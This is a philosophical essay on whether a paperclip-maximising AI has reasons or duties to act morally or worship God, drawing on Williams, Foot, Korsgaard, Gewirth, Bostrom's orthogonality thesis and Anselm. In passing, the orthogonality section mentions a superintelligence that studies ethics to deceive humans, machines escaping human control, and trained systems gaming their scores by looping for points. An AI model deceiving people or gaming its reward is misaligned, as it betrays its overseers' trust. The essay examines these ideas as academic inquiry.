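The argument's first step is weak because "He could enlist for that reason" is ambiguous. It may mean only that Owen would enlist if he were perfectly rational, or perfectly good. A defender of external reasons can agree, and add that Owen falls short of that standard. Or it may mean that some process starting from Owen's actual concerns would lead him to enlist. That reading would give Williams his conclusion, but only because it already assumes that reasons depend on those concerns.

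Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, thinks that everyone has misread Williams's argument. On his reading, to call something a reason for an action is to say that it would explain why the agent acted, if the agent were free of ignorance and error. Owen might enlist because he *believes* that the tradition is a reason, but then his belief explains his enlisting, and the tradition does not. This reading makes the argument more coherent, but it depends on a doubtful account of reasons. A reason to enlist could be whatever explains why enlisting would be a good thing to do, which is different from what would explain why Owen enlisted. Brunero, in *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, remarks that few of the philosophers who claim to understand Williams's argument find it convincing.

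Reasons for belief are a further problem for internalism. Brunero gives the example of someone who doesn't want to know how a film ends. If a reliable friend reveals that it ends tragically, that person has a reason to believe it, despite not wanting to know. Similarly, the proof gave the maximiser a reason to believe that God exists, whatever it wanted. If evidence can count in favour of a belief regardless of what someone wants, it isn't obvious why a duty could not count in favour of an action in the same way.

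Alan Goldman answers that belief by its nature aims at truth, while action by its nature aims at satisfying the desires that prompt it. Brunero objects that this makes it too easy for an action to succeed. Brunero once kicked his garage door in frustration at a household repair, hurting his foot and denting the door. The kick satisfied the desire that prompted it, but he still had more reason to walk away. Goldman can say that the kick frustrated deeper desires, but then he has to show that every action aims at satisfying the agent's desires as a whole. We have stipulated that the maximiser's actions do, but it doesn't follow that all actions do.

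### Morality and etiquette

Even if Williams is right about reasons, the duty to worship may apply to the maximiser. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), Foot explains how a rule can apply to someone without giving them a reason to follow it.

Her title refers to Kant's distinction between hypothetical and categorical imperatives. A hypothetical imperative applies to someone only because of something he wants. If we tell a traveller he should take a certain train because we think he's going home, and then learn that he isn't, we have to take the advice back. Moral judgements seem different, because we don't withdraw them when we learn that the person doesn't care. Kant concluded that they are categorical imperatives, which bind us whatever we want.

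Foot points out that rules of etiquette work in the same way. Etiquette requires a third-person reply to a third-person invitation, and the rule still applies to someone who thinks it is nonsense. Likewise, suppose a club secretary tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room. The secretary will not say "Sorry, I was mistaken" if the member replies that he is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care what the club thinks of him. Yet hardly anyone believes that such rules, by themselves, give everyone a reason to comply. Most people think moral rules do, and Foot asks what justifies that belief.

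Foot could find no good answer. In her phrase, we can convict a man who agrees that something is immoral and does it anyway of "villainy but not of inconsistency", because he may never have accepted morality as a rule for his own conduct. He need not be irrational either, since in her view people act irrationally when they defeat their own purposes. She suspects that the "binding force" of morality is largely a feeling left over from strict teaching. A person can feel that he *has* to keep a promise when nothing compels him, just as he can feel as if he is falling when he isn't moving downward.

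If Foot is right, a moral ideal can bind the maximiser in a weak sense without binding it in a strong one. The standard of worship would apply to it, so we could truly say that it failed to do what it ought to have done on Sunday. But the standard would have no normative authority over it, just as the green-hat rule has none over Anna. Foot's position fits the maximiser's own attitude well. It knows what morality requires but gives this little weight in deciding what to do, much as a busy man might with the rules of table manners.

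Critics feared that this would destroy morality, because a truly moral person does what is right without needing a further purpose. Foot replied that a person may care about other people's good for its own sake, and that charity requires exactly this. We could say the same about a believer who kneels because she loves God. Foot compared moral people to volunteers. She observed that the citizens of besieged Leningrad did not lose heart at the thought that only their shared devotion to the city stood between them and the Germans. Nakul Krishna asks whether a system that depends so heavily on what people happen to care about deserves to be called a morality. Many people want a morality that lets them say even someone who never volunteered has a reason to fight, and this system would not.

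Foot came to want this too. She later rejected the comparison with etiquette, as Women in Parenthesis note in an article for teachers, *Philippa Foot Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (2021). In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she argued that acting well is part of practical rationality for human beings, who need things like promises to live as humans do. Her later view might give the cruel husband a reason to change. Whether it gives the maximiser a reason is much less clear, because the maximiser is not human and gets along well without keeping its word.

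### The consistent Caligula

Some people easily accept that a machine has no reason to be good, but find it much harder to accept that a man has none. Sharon Street's "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) discusses Allan Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula, who values torturing other people above everything else. He is not confused about any facts, his values do not conflict, and he would keep them however long he reflected.

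Street accepts that this Caligula has no reason to stop. She thinks things matter only because creatures value them, so an agent's reasons follow from the agent's own values. If Caligula's values consistently favour torture, nothing else could make torture a mistake for him.

The historical Caligula very likely had reasons to behave better, even by Williams's standard, since he wanted people to admire him and his own guards murdered him at 28. Street thinks that fully coherent eccentrics seem impossible to take seriously partly because we picture them as ordinary people with one odd trait. Their whole outlook would have to be different, and we would find them as foreign as creatures from another planet. That may explain some of our resistance to her conclusion. But the victim's screams seem to count in favour of stopping however strange the torturer is, and a realist will say that they do.

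### The argument from agony

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit begins with a person's own pain. Suppose you know that something will put you in agony tomorrow. You have thought about this as carefully and vividly as anyone could, but you have no desire to avoid the agony, and it will not interfere with anything else you want. If reasons internalism is true, you have no reason to avoid it. Parfit thinks you plainly do, and concludes that internalism is false.

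An internalist could appeal to the desires you will have tomorrow, when you will badly want the pain to stop. This would also help with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of someone who is going to Israel in six months and doesn't care now that he will regret not knowing any Hebrew. But it gives up the idea that reasons depend on what the agent *already* wants. Other internalists accept that you have no reason to avoid the agony. They point out that nearly everyone hates pain, so we would feel sure we have a reason to avoid it whether or not reasons depend on desires. This explains our confidence without giving us any reason to think we are mistaken. Parfit's verdict on his own example seems more plausible to me.

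However, this argument falls well short of showing that the maximiser has a reason to worship God. Parfit took agony to involve intensely disliking what one is feeling, and the maximiser dislikes only a shortage of paperclips. The argument would therefore have to move from a person's own agony to other people's. Perhaps the pain of the patient in the ambulance gives the maximiser a reason not to melt the ambulance down. That step is attractive, but an egoist would accept that our own agony gives us reasons and deny that other people's does. Even if the patient's pain gives every agent a reason, God is not in agony when the maximiser does not worship. The argument removes an obstacle by showing that some reasons may not depend on desires, but whether the duty to worship is among them depends on why anyone owes God worship.

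In *Moral Realism* (2003), Shafer-Landau argues that when we blame a cruel man, we imply that he had a reason to act differently. If internalism were true, a torturer who still had a little pity could be to blame, but one who had none would escape blame. Brunero makes a similar point about a doctor who knows that a drug will harm her patient and prescribes it because she doesn't care. Her indifference doesn't excuse her in the way that ignorance might have.

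An internalist can answer that we blame people for something other than ignoring a reason, perhaps for acting from a character that lacks concern for others. We don't blame people for failing to save for their old age, though they ignore good reasons to do so. On this view, we could blame the doctor without first settling what reasons she had. We might even blame the maximiser, which has no concern for anyone, although some people would sooner compare it to a tiger, which we don't blame.

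Enoch offers a different argument in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). When Anna wonders which of two jobs to take, she is trying to find out which she has more reason to take, and she could get the answer wrong. She doesn't seem to be predicting her choice or measuring her desires. Enoch thinks we cannot help asking what we have reason to do when we deliberate, and that this justifies believing in truths about reasons, much as we are justified in believing in electrons because we need them to do physics. But the maximiser deliberates without asking Anna's question. Enoch can say that truths about reasons hold for it too, as truths about electrons would hold for an agent that never studied physics. His argument does not show this, however, because it starts from the needs of agents who ask what they have reason to do.

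A more general worry is that realists cannot explain what they add by telling the maximiser that it has a reason. Parfit thought that the idea of something counting in favour of an action is too basic to define, and he came to suspect that Williams lacked this idea. Some ideas do have to be basic, but if realists can only repeat that the maximiser has a reason, it is difficult for them to answer Williams's charge that such claims are bluff.

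### What we say when we condemn it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the maximiser to examine what is missing from views like Street's. He calls a view subjectivist if it makes what you should do depend ultimately on what you care about, after suitable reflection. Suppose you and the maximiser both reach an empty planet. You want to fill it with joy and love, the maximiser wants to fill it with paperclips, and you fight because neither of you will share. If subjectivism is true, then from an impartial point of view this war is no different from one between the maximiser and a machine that makes staples. Each side wants its own outcome, and nothing beyond what they want makes either outcome better.

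Carlsmith contrasts this with coming across a group of bored men kicking a homeless man for fun. He imagines telling them to stop. He would not be reporting his preferences or advising them on how to get what they want. Stephen Darwall, on whose work Carlsmith draws, uses Hobbes's distinction between counsel and command. If Bob is refusing chemotherapy that he would want if he thought clearly, you can counsel him to accept it, but his mistake doesn't entitle you to order him to. If Bob is standing on your foot, you can order him off.

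One way subjectivists can explain what is wrong with the men is to say that they are making a mistake by their own standards, because they would not endorse the beating if they reflected on it. That may be true of the men, but it is not true of the consistent Caligula or the maximiser. Even when it is true, pointing it out to someone is a way of giving them advice.

Finlay has suggested elsewhere that what counts as a reason depends on the concerns of the people who are talking. If so, we can truly say that a sadist has a reason to stop, because we are speaking from compassion, and likewise that the maximiser has a reason to leave the ambulance alone. But this reason lacks the authority we hoped for, because the maximiser can ignore it without being irrational, and two maximisers talking together could just as truly say that the driver has a reason to hand the ambulance over.

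Carlsmith's own suggestion is more promising. Agents with very different aims need rules that let them pursue those aims without destroying one another, and most of them have strong reasons to adopt and enforce such rules. Someone who tells the men to stop speaks for those rules, and treats the men as members of a community that the rules make possible. This gives a maximiser a reason to return the wire while it needs its neighbour, but not once it is strong enough to take the whole planet by itself, which is when its victims most need protection. An agent that cares only about paperclips has no interest in what rules it would have chosen before it knew how strong it would be, unless the answer affects paperclips. Carlsmith admits that the suggestion doesn't fully capture his reaction to the beating.

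A realist who wants to explain moral authority has to say more than that the maximiser is wrong about objective values. Carlsmith imagines that the one true aim is to maximise pleasure. We could then tell the maximiser, correctly, that it is pursuing the wrong thing. But we would be giving it information, as when we tell Bob about chemotherapy, and it is not clear why being right would entitle us to give it orders.

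A subjectivist can say more than that we oppose the maximiser. If Foot's comparison is sound, the maximiser violates a standard that applies to it, and the standard forbids destroying the ambulance because of what would happen to the patient, not because of what we want. The subjectivist can therefore condemn the maximiser, but has to give up the further claim that it has a reason to care. We usually want to make that claim about human beings because we hope to persuade them, so losing it matters less with the maximiser, which nobody expected to persuade.

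### Because God commands it

The duty to worship might be better able than other duties to give the maximiser a reason to act. Nobody issues a moral rule, but God could command the maximiser to worship, and many theists think his commands create obligations.

Hadsell, in *Divine authority as divine parenthood* (2024), distinguishes theoretical from practical authority. An expert has theoretical authority because her telling you something is a reason to believe it. Someone with practical authority can give you a reason to do something by telling you to do it. When Hadsell tells his son to clean his room, the boy gains a reason to clean it because his father said so. A bully who demands lunch money does not have this authority. The other children have a reason to hand it over only because he will hurt them if they don't.

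God could change the maximiser's reasons as the bully does, by threatening its paperclips, and even Williams would agree that it then had a reason to kneel. God would also have theoretical authority, so the maximiser would believe whatever he said about, for example, the price of steel. But neither the threat nor the theoretical authority gives God practical authority, which requires that the command itself be a reason to obey. The philosopher C. Stephen Evans therefore says that anyone who bases duties on God's commands must explain why we should obey them.

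Hadsell's explanation is that God is our parent. People who cause a child to exist have a duty to care for it and have a relationship with it, and they need authority over it to do so. God caused us to exist, so he has a similar duty. But he is holy and we are not, so he cannot have the relationship until he has made us fit for it. To do that, he needs the authority to give us commands.

The argument starts from the great worth of human beings and their deep need for relationships, so it might not extend to a machine that has no such need. More generally, God might need the right to reform the maximiser without its having any reason to cooperate, just as parents need the right to take a baby to the doctor without the baby needing a reason to go. Hadsell has to show that God needs obedience given for the right reason, and not just the right to act. He could plausibly say that a relationship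 requires willing cooperation. But the maximiser would cooperate willingly only if God first changed what it wanted, and then it would have an internal reason anyway.

God's authority therefore raises the same problem as morality's. Suppose every creature has a duty to obey its creator. We can ask whether this duty gives a reason to a creature that doesn't care about it, and the same three claims conflict, with obedience in place of worship. God's command does add someone whom the maximiser defies and who has the standing to complain. But a complaint can be justified, as the club secretary's would be, even if the one who receives it has no reason to listen.

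Unlike philosophers, the maximiser could ask God whether it has a reason to worship him. If God said yes, reasons internalism would be false, because God knows everything and does not lie. Williams would expect God to say that the maximiser has a duty to give him the hour of worship but no reason to do so. A motivational externalist would add that the maximiser could believe either answer and still go back to making paperclips.

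## Does being a rational agent commit it to morality?

The maximiser asked the priest what reason an agent like itself has to worship. Some philosophers think the reason comes from being an agent, whatever the agent wants. Their view, constitutivism, is that some norms bind every agent because accepting them is part of being an agent. If moral norms are among these, the maximiser commits itself to morality whenever it acts, even when it makes a paperclip. Once it noticed this, it would have to accept a moral ideal or contradict itself.

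### From purposes to rights

Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) starts from what any agent has to say about its own actions. Slightly simplified, his argument runs:

1. I am acting for a purpose.
2. So I regard my purpose as good, at least good enough to act for.
3. I cannot achieve any purpose without freedom and some basic well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
4. So I must have freedom and well-being.
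5. So I have a right to them, and others ought not to take them from me.
6. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
7. So every agent with purposes has the same right, and I ought to respect it.

Gewirth called the conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency and thought that any agent who rejects it contradicts himself. Armstrong mentions that the computational linguist András Kornai has taken the argument as a starting point for research on the morality of AI.

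Once an agent has claimed a right, Gewirth has a good argument for the sixth step. Suppose a man says he has a right to freedom because he is rich. He must then admit that he would lose the right if he lost his money, although he would need his freedom just as much. But the maximiser can refuse to claim a right at all. A chess player needs his queen to win without thinking his opponent has a duty to leave it alone. In the same way, the maximiser can need its factory without thinking anyone ought to let it keep the factory.

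Gewirth defends the fifth step by arguing that if I deny having the right, I have to accept that others are permitted to take my freedom away, which I can't do while insisting that I must have it. Bernard Williams objected in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that an agent can try to stop others from interfering without supposing that they have any obligation not to. In the same way, the maximiser can accept that no rule forbids a rival from seizing its factory and still build a fence to keep the rival out.

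The fourth step doesn't fit the maximiser either. It would scrap itself if a rival could make more paperclips from the metal, so it doesn't think it must have freedom and well-being.

Even if every step of Gewirth's argument were sound, the maximiser might just add the conclusion to its beliefs. It would then know that people have rights, just as it knows that it owes God an hour of worship, and it would carry on as before. Gewirth's followers can use a proof of what the maximiser must accept to predict what it will do only if what it accepts also motivates it.

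### From reflection to the value of humanity

Christine Korsgaard tries to build motivation in from the beginning. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she contrasts people with animals that simply act on their strongest desire. A hungry person can notice her hunger and ask whether to act on it, and she then needs a reason. Korsgaard argues roughly as follows:

1. A reflective agent acts on a desire only if she endorses it as a reason.
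2. She decides what to endorse by appeal to her practical identity, which is a description under which she values herself, such as being a mother, a doctor or a friend.
3. She could give up most of these identities, but she could not do without any, because she would then have no reason to do anything. Korsgaard calls being a creature of this kind our humanity.
4. So whenever she treats one of her identities as a source of reasons, she is also valuing her own humanity.
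5. Reasons are public, in that one person's reasons have a claim on others too. So she must value humanity in other people as well.

Anna, for example, has a reason to help with the move because she values herself as a friend. If she asks why being anyone's friend matters, Korsgaard thinks she will eventually have to answer that she needs some such role to have a life worth living. That answer makes sense only if she thinks a creature with this need is worth something.

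The first step of Korsgaard's argument does not apply to the ordinary maximiser, which compares expected numbers of paperclips and never considers whether to endorse its interest in them. Korsgaard could reply that it is therefore not a reflective agent but something like a very clever animal, and that her argument was never about animals. This is a fair reply, but it does not show that the maximiser is committed to morality.

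The paperclip zealot, which sincerely judges that everyone ought to make paperclips, is a better test. It can reflect, and it values itself as a maker of paperclips. But it can reject the fourth step by saying that its role matters because paperclips matter, not because it needs a role. Many people would answer in a similar way. A nurse asked why nursing matters would probably talk about her patients rather than her need for something to live for.

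The last step is also doubtful. Korsgaard imagines a stranger asking his tormentor how he would like it if somebody did that to him. She thinks the tormentor can't hear the question as mere noise and has to recognise that the stranger's pain gives him a reason to stop. But the tormentor could understand the question perfectly and conclude only that the stranger has a reason to want him to stop. The maximiser understands the patient in the ambulance in the same way.

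G. A. Cohen, commenting on Korsgaard's lectures, asked about a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. Korsgaard replied that the code does give him real obligations, but that if he reflected far enough he would find a deeper obligation to give up the role. The coherent Caligula, who would still value torture however long he reflected, makes this hard to believe. Allan Gibbard introduced this Caligula as a reply to Korsgaard, as Petersen (2016) notes in *Superintelligence as superethical*.

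In later work, Korsgaard argues that to act is to constitute oneself by pulling one's various impulses together into a single agent, and that only moral principles can do this properly. Perhaps a person who betrays his friends whenever it suits him does end up divided against himself. But the maximiser has only one goal, so it has nothing to pull together.

### Agents and shmagents

Suppose Korsgaard is right that nothing can be an agent without valuing humanity. In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) imagines someone who accepts this but says he is a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim agents must have. This person asks why he should want to be an agent instead.

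Enoch bases his objection on a comparison with games. Someone is playing chess only if he is trying to checkmate his opponent, and this aim determines which moves are correct. But if the building is about to collapse, the player should run, even if advancing the rook is the correct move. The rules of chess matter to him only if he has some reason to play. Enoch thinks that the norms of agency likewise matter only to someone who has a reason to be an agent, and that the nature of agency can't provide this reason.

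The maximiser is a good example of a shmagent. If Korsgaard told it that melting down the ambulance would not count as a genuine action, it would accept this and melt down the ambulance anyway.

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that, unlike chess, agency cannot be questioned from the outside. A chess player who leaves the board to think about whether chess is worth his time has stopped playing chess, but he is still exercising his agency. Every other activity also exercises agency, including wondering whether to be an agent. Ferrero admits that people can stop being agents, for instance by falling asleep or dying, but someone who decides to take a sleeping pill is still acting for reasons when he reaches for it. The shmagent who demands a reason to be an agent has already joined the practice of asking for and giving reasons, so he cannot be as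 indifferent to agency as he claims.

*The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015) also defends constitutivism, but denies that agency is inescapable. Silverstein argues that we could escape agency even if we had to act to do so, just as he can leave his office even though he first has to do something in it, such as stand up. He also reports Enoch's point that being unable to escape something wouldn't give it authority. For example, if someone is falling from a great height and can't stop, it is hardly useful to ask whether they should be falling, but it doesn't follow that they should.

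Silverstein's own reply depends on who is asking the question. Agents often ask whether to suspend their agency, as when they wonder whether to take a nap or have a third martini. A soldier may ask whether to end his agency for good by jumping on a grenade to save his comrades. These are ordinary practical questions that the norms of agency can settle, sometimes in favour of ceasing to be an agent. A creature that was not an agent would not be asking what it had reason to do, because that question makes sense only from an agent's point of view. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* makes the related point that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent, just as a woman who had no good reason to have a child still has reasons to feed it.

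These replies work fairly well against someone who insists on a reason to be an agent. But the maximiser can melt down the ambulance without joining the argument. The replies also don't show that morality is part of agency. Ferrero says he will not try to derive any substantive norms, and he describes agency only as the capacity to act in light of reasons and discuss them with others.

If constitutivists define an agent as anything that takes means to its ends, the maximiser is an agent, but nothing about morality follows. Requiring an agent to value humanity implies a great deal about morality but excludes the maximiser. To show that the maximiser has a moral ideal, constitutivists would need an account of agency that counts it as an agent and also commits it to morality, and neither Gewirth nor Korsgaard provides one.

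### What counts as a paperclip

Petersen thinks that an intelligent machine might be led to ethics by the difficulty of working out what its goal is. A machine told to maximise paperclips would need to know whether staples count, and whether a paperclip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or would snap as soon as anyone used it. It would also need to know whether paperclips still count once it has turned all the paper, and everyone who might have used them, into more paperclips. If only useful paperclips count, the maximiser has a reason to preserve some paper and the people who would use them.

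Programmers could not settle every such question in advance, so Petersen argues that the machine would have to learn its final goal. This seems impossible because of what he calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine corrects its goal by some standard, that standard was already its real final goal. If it uses no standard, it has changed its goal at random and learned nothing. Petersen proposes that the machine could look for the version of its goal that coheres best with its other aims and its beliefs. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide this reasoning but too formal to count as a goal itself. People seem to do something similar when they work out what they really want.

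Petersen borrows a character from Sharon Street to argue from coherence to ethics. Hortense, like Parfit's man, doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books painful surgery for Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified and cancel when Tuesday comes, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks Hortense looks more like two agents in conflict than one agent with odd tastes, which suggests that shared goals hold an agent together over time.

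For software that can copy and rewrite itself, the difference between a later self and a descendant hardly matters. The maximiser will expect both to continue its project. Petersen argues that it should therefore see itself as continuing the project of the people who built it, who wanted paperclips to hold paper together. Those people inherited aims from others, with no sharp line between one person's aims and another's. The maximiser would end up looking for the most coherent way to combine everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

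Petersen's argument is weakest where it moves from descendants back to ancestors. A shopkeeper may hope that his daughter will keep the shop going without thinking that he should have stayed on his father's farm. The maximiser has a good reason to want its descendants to make paperclips, since that will produce more paperclips. It has no such reason to adopt its designers' wider purposes. Petersen can answer that those purposes are relevant evidence while the maximiser is still unsure what its goal is. That seems right, but only for a machine that is trying to find out what its designers meant. A machine could instead make its goal coherent by deciding that anything of a certain shape is a paperclip, useful or not.

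Petersen himself allows for an exception. Perhaps someone could specify one exact paperclip, down to the alloy, shape and size, and give the machine the sole goal of having as many of these as possible. If that goal were enough for real intelligence, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble". We can imagine the maximiser this way, so it need not be uncertain about its goal.

### Thinking about goals

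Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that a generally intelligent machine could know exactly what its goal is and still ask whether the goal is worth having. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal, from general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental intelligence can go with any goal. But they think that a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, and that people who worry about paperclip maximisers have confused the two kinds of intelligence.

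Müller and Cannon illustrate this with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, hugely improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. It is assumed to be clever enough to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent to lose, yet never to realise that winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things matter more than Go. They think it is arbitrary to assume that the machine's insight would stop there.

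Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligence could consider any thought that people can, but might not conclude that it is true. For example, greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. He adds that if the machine takes "better" to mean "leads to more wins at Go", and cheating wins as often as honest play, it will correctly reject the claim that honest play is better.

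Häggström applies the same reasoning to a maximiser that considers switching its goal to preserving ecosystems. It would judge both goals by how many paperclips they lead to, so it would usually keep the one it has.

Häggström is persuasive about what the maximiser would choose, but assumes too quickly that by "better" it would mean whatever leads to more paperclips. It could ask whether preserving ecosystems is *morally* better, decide that it is, and still choose to make more paperclips. Müller and Cannon do consider a machine that has moral insight without moral motivation. They ask whether such a machine is possible, and say that anyone who relies on that possibility needs to defend it.

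Their main evidence on the other side is that people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised ones. But other concerns usually prompt these revisions. A lawyer may give up her hope of becoming a judge when she sees how rarely she is at home with her children, but only because she already cares about them. The maximiser cares only about paperclips, so it has no other concern to prompt a revision.

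Dung suggests in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the closest human equivalent to the maximiser's goal may be a basic drive, such as the drive to eat or breathe, which people don't revise. The comparison isn't perfect, since hunger strikers refuse food, but they do so for a cause they care about more.

### Discovering what is good

Some moral realists think the maximiser wouldn't need a second concern, because knowing the moral truth would be enough. A superintelligence would have to know calculus and that there are no married bachelors. They argue that a machine that reasons so well about abstract matters could also discover that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and that if it were fully rational, it would then pursue pleasure. We can imagine a brilliant machine that cares only about paperclips, but we can also imagine one that refuses to believe in evolution,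 and we don't expect a superintelligence to be like that.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has a similar doubt. In the usual story, the maximiser learns more moral philosophy than any human so that it can deceive us better, but never uses that knowledge to question its own goal. Aaronson admits that this is possible but denies that it is trivial.

Moral realism is not enough to support this argument. Häggström lists three things that would all have to be true:

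1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that learns them will act on them.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and he admits that if it holds, his own argument about ecosystems fails, because that argument assumed a machine could keep a fixed final goal however much it learned. Realism covers only the first item on the list. Moral truths might exist but be beyond the reach of some very clever agents, or an agent might learn them as it would any other fact, without changing its goals.

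The comparison with mathematics only partly supports the second item. Someone who believes that some bachelors are married contradicts himself, and careful reasoning will expose the mistake. Someone who thinks that only paperclips matter seems wrong without contradicting himself, which is why Gewirth had to work so hard to find a contradiction. An agent could therefore remove every inconsistency from its beliefs and still be wrong about morality.

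Realists can reply that reasoning involves more than searching for contradictions, because people can simply see on reflection that pain on a Tuesday is as bad as pain on a Wednesday. But people know what pain is like, and a machine that has never felt pain or pleasure may have less basis for such judgments. One suggestion is that it would give itself these experiences to find out whether they were as good or bad as people say. A maximiser would do so only if it expected this to lead to more paperclips.

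The philosopher John Danaher calls the argument for the third item the motivating belief objection. *Superintelligence 9*, a post for an online reading group, quotes his account of it at length. According to this objection, certain true beliefs necessarily motivate whoever holds them. If agents acquire more true beliefs as they become more intelligent, a superintelligence will have these beliefs too, so it must have some goals and cannot have others. If moral beliefs are among the motivating ones, it will behave morally.

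Bostrom has three answers, each meant to protect the orthogonality thesis even if some beliefs do motivate. One is that the agent might have another desire strong enough to override the moral motive. Danaher expects a committed realist to reply that moral beliefs would be the overriding ones. Another is that the agent might lack a faculty it needs to fully understand moral facts. Danaher finds this harder to defeat. He compares it to Alvin Plantinga's argument that evolution rewards whatever helps creatures survive, and that false beliefs might sometimes do this as well as true ones. Likewise, a machine might get what it wants without having true beliefs about everything. Bostrom's remaining answer is that a machine might be so alien that it has nothing like beliefs and desires. Danaher finds such a machine hard to imagine.

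All three answers allow for a dangerous machine, but none allows for the worship case. If a desire for paperclips merely overrides the maximiser's wish to worship, it will worship during a power cut, when it can't make paperclips anyway, so paperclips are not its only final goal. If it lacks the faculty needed to understand moral facts, it may not really know that it ought to worship. And if it has no beliefs, it knows nothing. An agent that knows its duty and is wholly unmoved requires motivational externalism, or at least a form of internalism that allows exceptions. Bostrom needs neither, because his claim requires only an intelligent agent that doesn't do what is right.

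Dung argues that even the strongest form of motivational internalism would not guarantee a moral machine. The argument for a guarantee is that if there are moral truths and a superintelligence can know them, it will judge that it ought to act on them, and if internalism is true, it will be moved to do so. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned toward internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. The true share is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

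However, internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what clever agents will do. Internalists can accept that a machine could say that killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turn everybody into paperclips. They say only that the machine was not sincerely judging that killing is wrong. Dung remarks that this is "not comforting."

A realist could insist that a machine with no real moral judgements would be missing some important truths, and so would not be superintelligent. But it would be missing a motivation rather than a truth, and it is hard to see why that should make it any worse at physics, strategy or metallurgy. The realist may still refuse to call it superintelligent, but as with "agent", that would change only how we describe what happened to the ambulance.

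### Possible and likely

None of these arguments shows that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is impossible. Armstrong uses a thought experiment to show how much someone who thinks it is impossible would have to believe. A powerful and truthful being orders humanity to design an efficient algorithm with a certain goal. It promises great rewards for success, threatens to destroy everyone if they fail, and says that nobody will ever run the algorithm, so there can be no moral objection to designing it. If no such algorithm could exist, humanity would fail even with a million years and enormous resources. This is very hard to believe when the goal is making paperclips. A constitutivist can still say that the result would not be a true agent, and an internalist can still say that it would make no moral judgements.

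Whether anyone is likely to build a maximiser is a separate question. Bostrom says in a footnote that it might not be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal, though he thinks a machine that wants paperclips would be easier to build than one with human values. Petersen's questions about staples and clamps are a reason to doubt that building the paperclip machine would be very easy.

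Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to ethically relevant facts may depend on each other. If so, generally intelligent machines would tend to become sensitive to ethical considerations too, and it would be difficult to remove this sensitivity without damaging their other abilities. Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning is not the same as being motivated to act morally. He also points to reinforcement learning, in which developers choose a score and train a system to raise it. Systems can become very good at raising almost any score, however pointless. Some trained on video games learned to go in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. But Dung leaves open whether training on an arbitrary score could give a system all the abilities a superintelligence would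 need.

The truth may also lie between the orthogonality thesis and Häggström's Tall Order. Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea that intelligent machines, as they revise their goals, might settle on one of a limited number of stable ones. If the orthogonality thesis is right, almost any goal could be stable, and if the Tall Order holds, only the morally correct one could be. Many goals might instead be unstable without morality being the only stable one.

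Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. Someone more convinced by his argument than he is could put it at 99 per cent and still agree that a paperclip maximiser is possible, since something can be very unlikely without being impossible.

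## Can an agent be bound by a duty that could never move it?

Even if being an agent does not commit the maximiser to morality, a duty might still bind it from outside, as parking rules bind a driver who never agreed to them. But a duty is a demand to do something, and it seems pointless to make demands of an agent that could never respond to them, just as it would be to make them of a landslide.

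Suppose three borrowers fail to return a coil of wire. The first has forgotten he has it, and would return it if someone reminded him. The second remembers, but he hasn't cared about anything since his wife died. He may care again by spring. The third is the maximiser, which remembers the wire and knows that it ought to return it, but no argument will ever make it care. Engineers could rebuild it, and it would rebuild itself for a large enough reward, but the duty could never move it. Most people would say that the two men ought to return the wire, though each has some excuse. It is less clear that we can say this about the maximiser.

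### An angel with one will

In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury imagined an agent very like the maximiser. In his dialogue *On the Fall of the Devil*, a teacher asks his student to suppose that God creates an angel and gives it only the will for happiness. They agree that this angel could not will anything else. According to *Why Can’t the Devil Get a Second Chance?* (2017), it would will as much happiness as it could get, whether or not doing so was just.

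The teacher concludes that the angel would be neither just nor unjust, because it could not help willing as it did. He reaches the same verdict about an angel with only the will for justice, which could not help willing what is right. To be just, an angel needs both wills, so that it can keep to justice when its will for happiness conflicts with it. *Anselm's 'On the Fall of the Devil' and the Will for Happiness* (2013) presents having both wills as a condition of free will, because a free angel must be able to follow either one.

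If we replace happiness with paperclips, the maximiser seems to be in the angel's position. It is less like the devil, who had a will for happiness and a will for justice, and gave up justice to get more happiness. St Anselm Institute's *Anselm Fall of the Devil* notes that Anselm's angels know everything their minds can reach, and that the devil fell despite this. The maximiser also knows what it owes, but it never had a will for justice.

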